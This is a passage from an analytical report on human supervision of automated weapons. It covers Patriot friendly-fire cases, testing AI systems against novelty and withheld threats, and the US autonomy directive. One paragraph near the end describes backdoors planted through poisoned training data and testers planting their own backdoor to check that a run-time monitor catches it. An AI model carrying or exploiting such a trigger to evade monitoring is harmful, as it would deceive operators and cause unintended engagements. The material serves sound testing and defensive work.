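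Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time or information with which to overrule the system. That seems right about the Tornado, since an expert at the same screen would have seen the same symbol and received no identification reply. Waiting might have helped more than closer scrutiny. The British board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But crews who believe a missile is coming at them risk their lives by waiting. Expertise would have been more useful with the F/A-18, where knowing that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode could have prevented the launch.

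Hawley draws on long experience and earlier research to explain how human supervision can fail, but he does not say how often crews accept wrong classifications.

### What an operator can check in a minute

To stop a wrong engagement, an operator has to notice it, find a reason to doubt the classification, decide and act while the missile can still be recalled. The reason for doubt has to come from a source other than the classification. A safety pilot on the X-62A can look out of the window, but the Patriot crew were inside a control station and got almost all their information from the system they were supposed to check.

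More time does not help if the information is hard to use. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding writes that four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, and that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. The crew nevertheless reported that it was descending. The display did not indicate how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. One engineer had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator during development.

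People also misidentify targets when automation plays little part. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In March 2026 three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that a fighter was suspected, which would mean that a pilot made the mistake.

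CNA concludes that a person at the trigger is a weak safeguard and that people should make some critical decisions earlier. From 2009, for example, planners in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations, and civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. In the Tornado's case, people had weeks in which they could have narrowed the missile definition, loaded the IFF codes and planned routes around the batteries. However, a narrower definition could miss a missile that Iraq had acquired in secret.

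### Holding fire by default

If the operator does nothing, a Patriot battery fires in automatic mode and holds fire in semi-automatic mode. If an operator fails to respond in time in 20% of cases, a battery in automatic mode will fire at one in five of the friendly aircraft that the software mistakes for missiles, even if the operator's judgement is otherwise perfect. In semi-automatic mode, it will let one in five real missiles through.

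Holding fire is therefore the better default when friendly aircraft are common and missiles are rare, as in 2003. In a mass missile attack it could be disastrous, because operators could not approve the launches fast enough. Hawley accepts the automatic mode for such attacks. But somebody has to notice when one situation turns into the other and switch modes.

The standby order after the Tornado shootdown was meant to hold fire by default. It failed because it delayed only the launchers, and the software could still fire as soon as they were ready. A safer arrangement would have required a separate command to fire.

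After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That rule would have prevented the Tornado shootdown. But there is often too little time to ask permission before intercepting a ballistic missile, and Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The order caused no missed interceptions only because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Earlier in the war, the batteries had engaged nine missiles, none of which did any damage. A delay in engaging even one of those might have killed more people than the two shootdowns did, especially if it had carried a chemical warhead, as commanders feared.

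### Independent information

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and connecting Patriot better with other radars. It thought the armed forces were "a long way" from sharing tracks reliably. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio for battalion command posts and better classification software among the improvements the Army made.

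Information from a different kind of sensor is more useful than a second Patriot's classification, because a different sensor is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as the first Patriot. Getting that information costs money and takes time, and an enemy can jam the link. Return corridors restrict where pilots can fly, and an enemy who discovers them could use them too.

Shared data can also introduce errors. Ding describes a disputed reconstruction of the *Vincennes* case in which the computer changed the airliner's track number to match one from another ship. The old number then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have heard about an aircraft that really was descending. An alert whenever a track's number changed could have prevented the confusion, but it would have added another message to a busy screen.

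### Authority to stop an engagement

A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not doing so. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command ultimately said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The authority to stop an attack is of little use if people with doubts cannot be heard. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports the Navy's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The cruiser had returned to the area three days earlier and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. According to *How USS Gettysburg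 Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard, and the Navy criticised a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members challenge a mistaken assumption.

A force could let any qualified crew member halt an engagement, but a nervous or mistaken one could then stop the interception of a real missile, leaving little time to start again. The rule would be easier to defend for a single doubtful track than for a mass attack, when the crew may have no time to retry an aborted interception.

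### Training on system failures

Before 2003, Patriot training relied on what the Army's board called "rote drills". Crews practised procedures to qualify, and the Army's 2003 paper says this focus limited their ability to carry out their missions. It also found that soldiers knew little about the settings loaded into the system at start-up or how these affected the battle. A crew that does not know which mode or criteria the software is using can hardly judge when to distrust it.

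The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to the training, and instructors teach operators to query the system to see why it classified a track as it did. This is probably the most useful habit they can learn, because it shows them the speed, height and direction behind a symbol, which they can compare with what an aircraft would do. If the classifier were a neural network, the operator might get no comparable explanation, since nobody would have written down its criteria.

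Such training takes time and experienced people. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Too many staged failures could also teach crews to distrust correct warnings and hesitate over a real missile. Exercises would need to include enough correct warnings for operators to learn to tell them from false ones.

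It is also hard to train for a failure that nobody has imagined. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of later Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not seen before.

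## Testing for surprise: injected novelty and withheld threats

Like the instructors who train Patriot crews, people who test learning systems can rehearse the failures they know about but cannot list every condition that an enemy or a poor simulator will produce. They can, however, keep some conditions secret from the developers and measure how the system performs under them.

### Why a random sample misses the simulator's omissions

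Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, perhaps a fifth, train the system on the rest and test it on the part it has not seen. If all the data came from one simulator, both parts leave out the same conditions. For example, if the simulator cannot produce snow, the test set contains no snow. Adding images makes the measured error rate more precise, but only for weather that the simulator can produce.

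Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system errs on 2% of test images and 40% of snowy ones, and that a fifth of the images in the field show snow. If the simulator is accurate in every other respect, the error rate in the field is 9.6%, nearly five times the test result. No random sample from this simulator could reveal the 40% error rate. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on Air Force testing, gives a similar example of a model that is inaccurate below freezing because it was not trained on data from such weather.

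Randomly splitting real recordings into training and test sets can also produce misleading scores. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the next for testing, the system can score well by memorising. Testers can avoid this by keeping all the data from each flight or recording session in the same set.

### Withholding a class of threat

A stricter test withholds a whole class from training, as researchers did with one of the 4G base stations. Testers can repeat this with each class in turn, which for 12 types of radar means 12 training runs. They should report each result separately. A detector that notices 11 of the unknown radars 95% of the time and the twelfth only 5% of the time averages 87.5%, but an enemy could exploit its weakness by using the twelfth radar.

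Testers also have to remove a withheld threat's close variants from the training data. If one of a launcher's three variants stays in, the other two are no longer very surprising.

The hardest test may be to withhold the threats that most resemble harmless objects. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* describes a test of software that detects attacks on computer networks, in which the researchers left out one family of attacks at a time. Performance fell substantially for the family hardest to separate from harmless traffic, but not for the one that differed most from the other attacks. If the same is true of vehicles, a missile launcher on a civilian lorry chassis would be a harder test than a tank with an unfamiliar shape.

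Even so, testers can only withhold threats they already know about. To estimate how the system will handle threats that are new to it, they have to assume that the enemy's next weapon will be about as unfamiliar to the system as the ones they left out.

### Splitting the data by date

Testers can also train a system on everything recorded before a certain date and test it on what came later. Splitting the data at random would let the system learn from examples newer than some of those in its test, an advantage no system has in the field.

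The RAND study by Steier and colleagues, which recommends such tests, found that distribution shift significantly limits how well AI detects intrusions and malware, and that the shift is easier to detect in some datasets than in others. To illustrate the study's shelf-life estimate with invented numbers, suppose a detector trained on data up to June is right 96% of the time in July, 94% in August and 92% in September. If it keeps losing two points a month, it will fall below a required 85% in January, so its owner should plan to retrain it by the end of the year.

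Steier and colleagues also recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares old and new data directly. For one measured feature, such as the duration of a network connection, let F(x) be the share of values no greater than x. The test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of | F_old(x) − F_new(x) |

If 70% of connections used to last under ten seconds and now 45% do, D is at least 0.25. With 1,000 connections in each sample, chance alone produces a D above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so the traffic has almost certainly changed. With 100,000 in each, that threshold drops to about 0.006, and the test will detect changes too small to matter.

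The test needs no labels, so it is easy to repeat. But it measures how far the inputs have moved, not how many answers are now wrong. The outlier flags on radar images had the same weakness and did not track accuracy. Retraining on newer data is a remedy, but Steier and colleagues point out that if only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits how good the system can become.

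### Changing the simulator, the sensor and the opponent

A second simulator can reveal whether a system has learned the first one's faults, unless both simulators have the same faults. In November 2025, 25 specialists in AI for defending computer networks met online to discuss the environments used to train it. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, warn against leaving ordinary users out of these environments. An agent trained without them may stop an attack but also cut off everyone's legitimate traffic.

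Changing the sensors and controls can be just as revealing. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) took an agent that had learned a video game in simulation and made it watch a screen through a camera and play through an emulated keyboard. The hardware cost less than $400, not counting two computers. The agent's performance fell by 1,160% relative to the human level, a drop that was presumably so large because the agent had played far better than a person in simulation. An agent trained directly on the physical equipment reached about 49% of the human level after 10 million steps. The game's rules had not changed, so the loss came from the physical connection between the game and the agent, which a test inside the simulator would not have included.

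Replaying field recordings exposes a system to conditions that nobody thought to simulate. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes a study that tested malware detectors on four outside datasets. One contained threats gathered from working networks, and another came from red teams, groups that play the attacker. The detectors often did worse on the outside datasets than on data similar to their training data.

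Replaying recordings is a better test for classifiers than for AI pilots. A classifier's label does not change the radar signal it receives. But a recorded opponent cannot react to an AI pilot, so once the AI departs from what the original pilot did, the rest of the recording is no longer realistic.

To test a system against an opponent who reacts, testers need a red team that can watch a trial, change its methods and try again while the system stays fixed. According to Hicks and colleagues, most simulated attackers in network defence follow a fixed strategy, and simplistic or predictable attackers produce brittle defences. A red team could include trained adversaries like those that beat the Go programs, as well as people, who can invent tricks that the simulator does not allow. Testers also need new attacks after each repair, as with the Go programs.

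### SAIL-ON: new rules for Monopoly

DARPA tried to introduce such surprises systematically in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the programme aimed to find ways to quantify novelty, build systems that respond appropriately to it, and demonstrate those systems in several fields. Some teams built agents for a known task, while others changed the task and kept the changes secret.

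One of the tasks was the board game Monopoly, in which players buy properties and charge each other rent. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe the software that inserted the changes, which could produce hundreds of them. They came in three broad kinds:

- attribute novelties, which alter a property of something familiar, such as a rent or a colour,
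- class novelties, which add something of a new kind, such as a building that is neither a house nor a hotel,
- representation novelties, which rearrange how the game presents things, for example by scrambling the order of the board.

A change that looks small can be important. In Monopoly, a player normally has to own every property of one colour before building on any of them. If Boardwalk, one of the two dark blue properties, turns lime green, its owner can build immediately because no other property shares its colour. An agent that doesn't notice the change can still play legally, but it will miss the chance to build early. If both dark blue properties turn lime green, the board looks more different but the strategy stays the same.

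*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the evaluation, in which each trial consisted of 100 games against three simple opponents. At some point the evaluators inserted one change, which stayed in force for the remaining games. They did not tell the teams which changes were possible. The agents had to react during play because the programme did not let them go offline to retrain.

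Before each decision, the agent entered by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues calculated the value of the position that each possible move would lead to. The calculation used the worth of the agent's assets, its expected rent income and payments, and its chances of completing a colour group. It did not rely on a trained neural network. Rents, prices and dice probabilities were numbers in the calculation, so when the agent detected a new rent, it replaced the old number and used the new one in all later decisions.

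Some changes take longer to notice. The agent could read a rent directly from the game but had to infer a loaded die by combining the rolls with its earlier expectation. For example, an agent might start as if it had already seen each face ten times. If 15 of the next 30 rolls were sixes, it would estimate the chance of a six as (10 + 15) / (60 + 30), or 28%, although half the new rolls were sixes. With a weaker starting expectation, the agent would react sooner but also mistake more lucky streaks for loaded dice.

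### Time to detection, false alarms and recovery

An agent that announces a change before every game will never miss one, so scoring must penalize false alarms. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, uses SAIL-ON's measures. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent raises no alarm before the change and reports it afterward. The detection delay is the number of changed tasks up to and including the one in which the agent raises the alarm, so the best possible delay is 1. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts the delay in time steps and measures false alarms separately, in the unchanged environment. Separate figures are more useful to a commander, because a late alarm and a false one have different consequences.

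*NovPhy* measures recovery by how often the agent succeeds once it has finished adapting and by the area under its whole success curve. Agents with the same final success rate can still differ in the area under the curve. For example, two agents' success rates might drop to 30% after a change and later recover to 70%, one after 20 missions and the other after five. Over 40 missions, the slower agent can expect 20 successes and the faster one 26.

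The Monopoly evaluators used the share of games won and a correct-detection rate like the one in *NovPhy*. The table gives the results for the agent built by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues and for the best competitor in each setting.

| Change | Correct detection | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
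| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent was good at detecting changed attributes, probably because it already had a number for each of them. It detected fewer than half of the new classes, for which it had no such number. The detection rates are rough, and differences of a few points mean little, because many settings appear to have had only about 25 to 30 trials (the competitor's 3.33%, for instance, is one in 30).

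Higher detection rates often did not come with better performance. The agent correctly detected fewer than a third of the hard representation changes, yet it won more games than in ordinary Monopoly. Some changes evidently make the game easier for a strong player, or don't affect its strategy. The agent detected nearly half of the hard class changes, but its share of wins fell from 76% to 29%, little more than the 25% that each of four equal players would get. Detecting a change helps an agent only if it also has a better response available. The best competitor detected only 24% of these changes but won 43% of its games.

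The evaluators' main measure of recovery divided an agent's win rate after the change by a baseline agent's win rate before it. A strong player can score well on this measure without adapting. Dividing by the agent's own earlier win rate removes that advantage. The agent kept about 38% of its former win rate after hard class changes and about 92% after easy attribute changes.

The results also don't show whether the policies that armed forces are training could do as well. Two of the three teams first evaluated with this software did not use reinforcement learning. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that a policy learned through reinforcement learning would need retraining even after a simple change in rent. If they are right, an agent like those on the X-62A might need an explicit model of the things likely to change, in addition to its learned policy.

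### A strike mission and a longer-range missile

US Navy researchers and colleagues at the research company CUBRC applied the method to a simulated air strike. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a mission in which an agent must destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers. The agent learned the task with a fixed missile range. When the range increases, the missiles shoot the aircraft down, and the agent, which does not recognise the change, keeps sending aircraft that are also destroyed.

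The programme sorted novelties into eight levels, according to what they affect. Chadwick and colleagues gave examples for each in this mission:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | A civilian town near the target |
| Agents | Missiles with a longer range |
| Actions | A launcher that turns out to be a decoy |
| Relations | A broken sensor that sends no data |
| Interactions | A compromised sensor that sends false data |
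| Rules | New no-fire zones |
| Goals | A launcher crew that now hunts the aircraft instead of guarding the store |
| Events | An enemy fighter that arrives halfway through |

A higher level is not necessarily harder to handle. An agent may cope easily with a new fighter that appears on its radar and fail completely against false sensor data. Some changes are too small to matter, such as a missile that flies 51 kilometres when the agent expected 50. Chadwick and colleagues want metrics that account for these changes without focusing on them.

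The agent in Monopoly could usually read a new rent off the board, but the strike agent may have to infer the range of an enemy missile from its losses. Suppose it initially gives a 5% chance to a new, longer-range missile, and that an aircraft on this route is lost 10% of the time against the old missile and 80% against the new one. If the losses are independent, the probability of a new missile rises to 30% after one loss, 77% after two and 96% after three. Even an agent that reasons perfectly would lose two aircraft before it considered a new missile the more likely explanation, although a detection delay of two would be an excellent result in Monopoly.

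Chadwick and colleagues give an agent 1 point for destroying the target without losses, half a point for aborting and nothing for failure. The half point is sensible because turning back can be the right response to an unknown missile, but it also sets the acceptable risk. An agent's expected score for attacking equals its probability of success, so it does better by attacking whenever that probability is above 50%. Few commanders would send a crewed aircraft at those odds. Raising the score for aborting to 0.9 would make the agent turn back unless its chance of success was above 90%, although a commander in a desperate situation might want to lower the score instead.

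### Surprises from a generator

Inventing changes by hand is slow and limited to what people can imagine. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the company ISL have proposed letting software invent some of them. In *A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems*, Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues (2025) tried this on a simulated airborne radar that uses neural networks to find moving vehicles on the ground.

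One research team began with 5,000 simulated radar maps of a stretch of the Californian coast. On average, its best network located targets to within a fraction of one map cell. The team then made the unwanted echoes from the ground four times as powerful, and performance fell significantly. In response, the team enlarged the radar's simulated antenna from 10 by 5 elements to 20 by 10. Retraining the network might not have solved the problem.

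In the last phase, a generative network produced new maps of ground echoes in less than 4 milliseconds each, compared with 900 for the simulator. The team hopes to find "Black Swan" events this way, rare and possibly catastrophic situations that human testers would not think of.

Speed helps to find rare combinations of known conditions. But if the generator learned from the simulator's maps, as the comparison suggests, then like domain randomisation it cannot produce kinds of terrain or jamming that the simulator leaves out. Any strange maps it produces may also be unlikely or even physically impossible, so someone still has to check whether a failure on one of them matters.

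### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes every trial. If it fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3% after 100 trials without a failure, and about 1% after 300. To show that a Patriot-like system mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in a million for a missile, testers would need about three million observations without an error. One failure in n trials raises the limit to roughly 4.7/n, so a system that fails once in 100 trials may still have a failure rate of almost 5%.

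Under this rule, even if a Have Remy agent had succeeded at all of its roughly 20 test points, its true failure rate could have been as high as 14%.

The limit on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those in the trials, in the same proportions. If a system passes all 300 trials, divided equally among ten kinds of decoy, testers can claim a failure rate of at most 1% for that mixture. For any one kind the limit is about 10%, because each had only 30 trials. An enemy could use only the kind that fools the system most often.

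Repeating tests on the same radars can also create false confidence. If a detector faces ten withheld radars 100 times each and detects them every time, that looks like 1,000 successes and an upper limit of 0.3% on the miss rate. But if a detector that misses a radar once tends to miss it every time, the test amounts to ten independent trials, and the detector could still miss about a quarter of new radar types. Testing ten more types would roughly halve that figure, while more runs with the same ten would not improve it much.

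Strictly speaking, testers have to restart their count of tests whenever the software changes, as it did on the X-62A. This is one reason US policy on autonomous weapons requires retesting after changes. With a neural network, it is hard to tell which changes are small enough to leave the earlier evidence valid.

### Air Force testing and the Pentagon's test office

The National Academies found that the Air Force's existing methods can detect some of these problems. Tests on held-out data reveal attacks that lower overall performance, and operational tests can reveal the effects of weather or terrain. They also found that even a sensor software update can shift the data enough to matter.

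Backdoors are harder to find. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may teach a model to make a chosen mistake whenever a trigger appears, such as a certain mark on a vehicle. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests. Testers cannot try every trigger, so the National Academies suggest that they plant a backdoor of their own, make the model fail, and check that a run-time monitor detects the failure. This does not uncover a real backdoor, but it gives evidence that the monitor would catch the effects of one, at least when they resemble the staged failure. The National Academies also want red teams to work closely with testers, and warn that ordinary attacks on software and networks may be a larger risk than attacks designed for AI.

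Pentagon guidance has moved towards simulation. Instruction 5000.97, which Guerci and colleagues cite, requires new programmes to build and maintain computer models of a system throughout its life, a practice called digital engineering. This makes it cheaper to vary test conditions, but more decisions then depend on the models being right. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that military AI is advancing faster than the testing practices needed for troops to trust it, especially where the enemy cuts communications.

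The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which should check such claims independently, has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its earlier staff. The armed services run most trials themselves, so the cut does not halve the amount of testing. But withheld threats and unannounced changes work only if someone outside the development team chooses them, and DOT&E was one of the few offices with the independence and access to do so.

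### Logging and shadow running

Testing has to continue after a system enters service, because the enemy and the weather will create conditions that the testers did not. At a minimum, a log should record the system's inputs, outputs and confidence, the software version and the operator's actions. It should also include a random sample of uneventful inputs, for the same reason that Ukrainian crews need footage of unflagged trucks.

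Developers can try a new version by shadow running, in which it receives the same live data as the version in service but its answers control nothing. Suppose the two versions classify 10,000 vehicles and disagree about 400. Analysts need to examine only those 400 to compare the versions. If the new one is right about 300, the old one about 80 and neither about the remaining 20, the new version makes 220 fewer errors. The other 9,600 answers may include mistakes that both versions share, which are likely if both learned from the same simulator.

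Shadow running is less informative for an agent that flies or manoeuvres. If the agent would have turned left but the pilot turned right, testers cannot tell from the log how the enemy would have reacted to the left turn.

### Missing labels and thresholds for withdrawal

Calculating an error rate requires knowing the right answers, which are rarely available in combat. A destroyed vehicle may burn beyond recognition or lie behind enemy lines, and a vehicle the system ignored usually drives away. The cases people can check are also a biased sample, because drone video is clearest in good weather, when the classifier probably does best too.

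If analysts can check 60 of 100 strikes and find that 54 hit real targets, the obvious estimate of the share that hit real targets is 90%. The true figure could be anywhere from 54%, if all 40 unchecked strikes hit decoys, to 94%, if all of them hit real targets. It is probably nearer the top of that range, but the data alone cannot establish this. Sending a second drone to inspect ten of the unchecked sites, chosen at random, would reveal more about the unchecked strikes than another 60 easy confirmations.

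Commanders should decide before deployment how many errors will make them withdraw the system, because during a battle they will be tempted to explain each error away. Suppose a classifier passed its tests with a 5% error rate, and analysts check 100 of its answers each week. If the unit withdraws the classifier after any week with ten or more errors, one whose true error rate has risen to 15% would be withdrawn in the first week 94% of the time. But a classifier still at 5% has a 2.8% chance of reaching ten errors in any week, and a 77% chance of being withdrawn unnecessarily at least once in a year. Raising the threshold to 12 errors lowers that yearly chance to about 20%, and the worse classifier would still be withdrawn in the first week 84% of the time.

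An enemy who learns of the threshold might use a week of cheap decoys to get a unit to switch off a classifier that was still finding most of the real vehicles. The unit can reduce this risk by withdrawing the system only from the area or type of target where the errors occurred. It also needs people who have kept up enough practice to do the work by hand.

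## What a weapon may do when conditions change: the US directive on autonomy

A unit can withdraw a classifier after it performs poorly, but a weapon already in flight must respond immediately to conditions that nobody tested. The main US policy on what it may do is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

The 2023 text may be out of date. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

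### What the directive covers

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find and rank possible targets and steer itself to the chosen one. By these definitions, Ukraine's Hornet drones are semi-autonomous as long as the operator picks the target, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon supervised by an operator.

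The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that it does not require a "human in the loop". The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, which the Pentagon can change. The targeting doctrine it revised in April already describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

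Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exemption, so a weapon of the kind that caused the 2003 shootdowns could skip the senior review, but it would still have to be tested.

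The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also objected that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones.

### Adaptive opponents and limits of time and area

Under the directive, testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version said testing and training would "ensure" this. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, because a weapon that passes 300 trials can still have a failure rate of 1%. But the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient.

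The phrase "realistic and practicable" is also new. Under it, testers don't have to prepare for countermeasures that no enemy could mount, but somebody has to judge what is realistic. Before KataGo lost to the ring attack, a Go expert might well have dismissed the attack as a blunder no serious opponent would try.

The directive's definition of failure includes those caused by jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a developer cannot excuse an attack on the wrong target by saying that nobody foresaw the decoy. Under this definition, minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets.

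A weapon must also complete each engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive's 2012 version limited only the time. A munition cruising at 150 kilometres per hour with a 40-minute limit could obey that rule and still end up 100 kilometres away, perhaps in a neutral country.

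Commander's intent also determines what counts as a mistake. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The 2003 shootdown of the British Tornado was an unintended engagement under this definition, even though the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement.

### Retesting after changes

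Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, further changes must go through appropriate testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. The amount of testing depends partly on the weapon's "operating states", such as searching, tracking, waiting for the operator and attacking. Each new or revised state needs its own tests. The directive also refers to a state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move from one state to another. If an update lets a drone go from tracking to attacking without waiting for the operator, the matrix changes even though no state is new, and the whole weapon may have to repeat its operational tests.

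Even when a weapon stays the same, the service that owns it must watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing. Senior officials must review an approved autonomous weapon again if developers modify it and the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those in the earlier review.

The Pentagon may not consistently watch for such changes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI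 rather than the directive. Still, a service that does not monitor a weapon is unlikely to notice when the weapon's test evidence no longer applies.

### An unknown radar and no link

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has orders to photograph a railway bridge by noon without alerting the enemy. It must avoid known radars and stay west of a border. It carries missiles but may fire them only at targets that an operator selects. Halfway there, jamming cuts its link to the operator, and its receiver picks up a radar that matches nothing in the threat library.

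If the aircraft were unarmed, the directive would not apply. Even for an armed one, the rule about ending an engagement or asking an operator covers only the use of force. Flying around a radar is not an engagement, so most of what the aircraft does next has to be based on the commander's intent.

| Response | What the aircraft does | Does it need a new decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Flies on as planned | Not if the risk is within the commander's limit |
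| Choose another tested behaviour | Flies around the radar | Not if the detour respects the border, the fuel reserve and the deadline |
| Ask | Tries to restore the link | No, but it may lose time or reveal itself |
| Withdraw | Returns to base | Not if the commander accepted this outcome in advance |
| Learn a new behaviour | Experiments and changes its policy | Yes |

An aircraft ordered to avoid only known radars would, if it followed the order literally, fly on when it met an unknown one. The commander obviously wanted to avoid detection, so continuing could follow the order but defeat its purpose. A limit on risk expresses the intent better. If the commander accepts a 5% chance of losing the aircraft, and a missile radar in this position would lead to its loss 40% of the time, the aircraft may continue if the chance that this is a missile radar is at most 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%. For a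 radar that nobody has recorded, that chance is largely a guess, so planners should choose a cautious default before take-off.

For the detour, the aircraft could treat the radar like the most dangerous type in its library and stay as far away as it would from that type. Suppose it has fuel for 600 kilometres, must land with enough for 60, and has 420 still to fly. A detour of 90 kilometres would leave enough for 90, but one of 150 would leave only 30. Testers have tried this manoeuvre, so it needs no new approval. But they could not test whether the new radar has a longer range than the most dangerous type in the library.

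Asking the operator is usually the best way to resolve a doubt about intent, but an aircraft can't do that while an enemy is jamming its link. It could climb, or fly back to where it last had contact. If the link stayed jammed, the directive would require it to end any attack that it could not finish within its limits.

Withdrawal has drawbacks, even though it seems safe. If troops are due to cross the bridge at noon and depend on the photographs, their commander may prefer to risk the aircraft. An enemy who learns that unfamiliar signals turn aircraft back could also place a cheap transmitter with an invented waveform next to anything he wants to protect.

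The aircraft might learn a new behaviour by making short probes into the radar's coverage, observing how the radar reacts and adjusting its policy. Nobody would have tested or approved the resulting policy, and a wrong guess could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

The aircraft could also act against the radar. Before it fired a missile, an operator would have to select the radar as a target, and the operator can't do that without a communications link. The rules on jamming are less clear. The directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would probably cover a jammer. But jamming would reveal the aircraft, so it could violate the commander's intent even if policy allowed it.

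### When the target changes after approval

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now search the area for them one by one.

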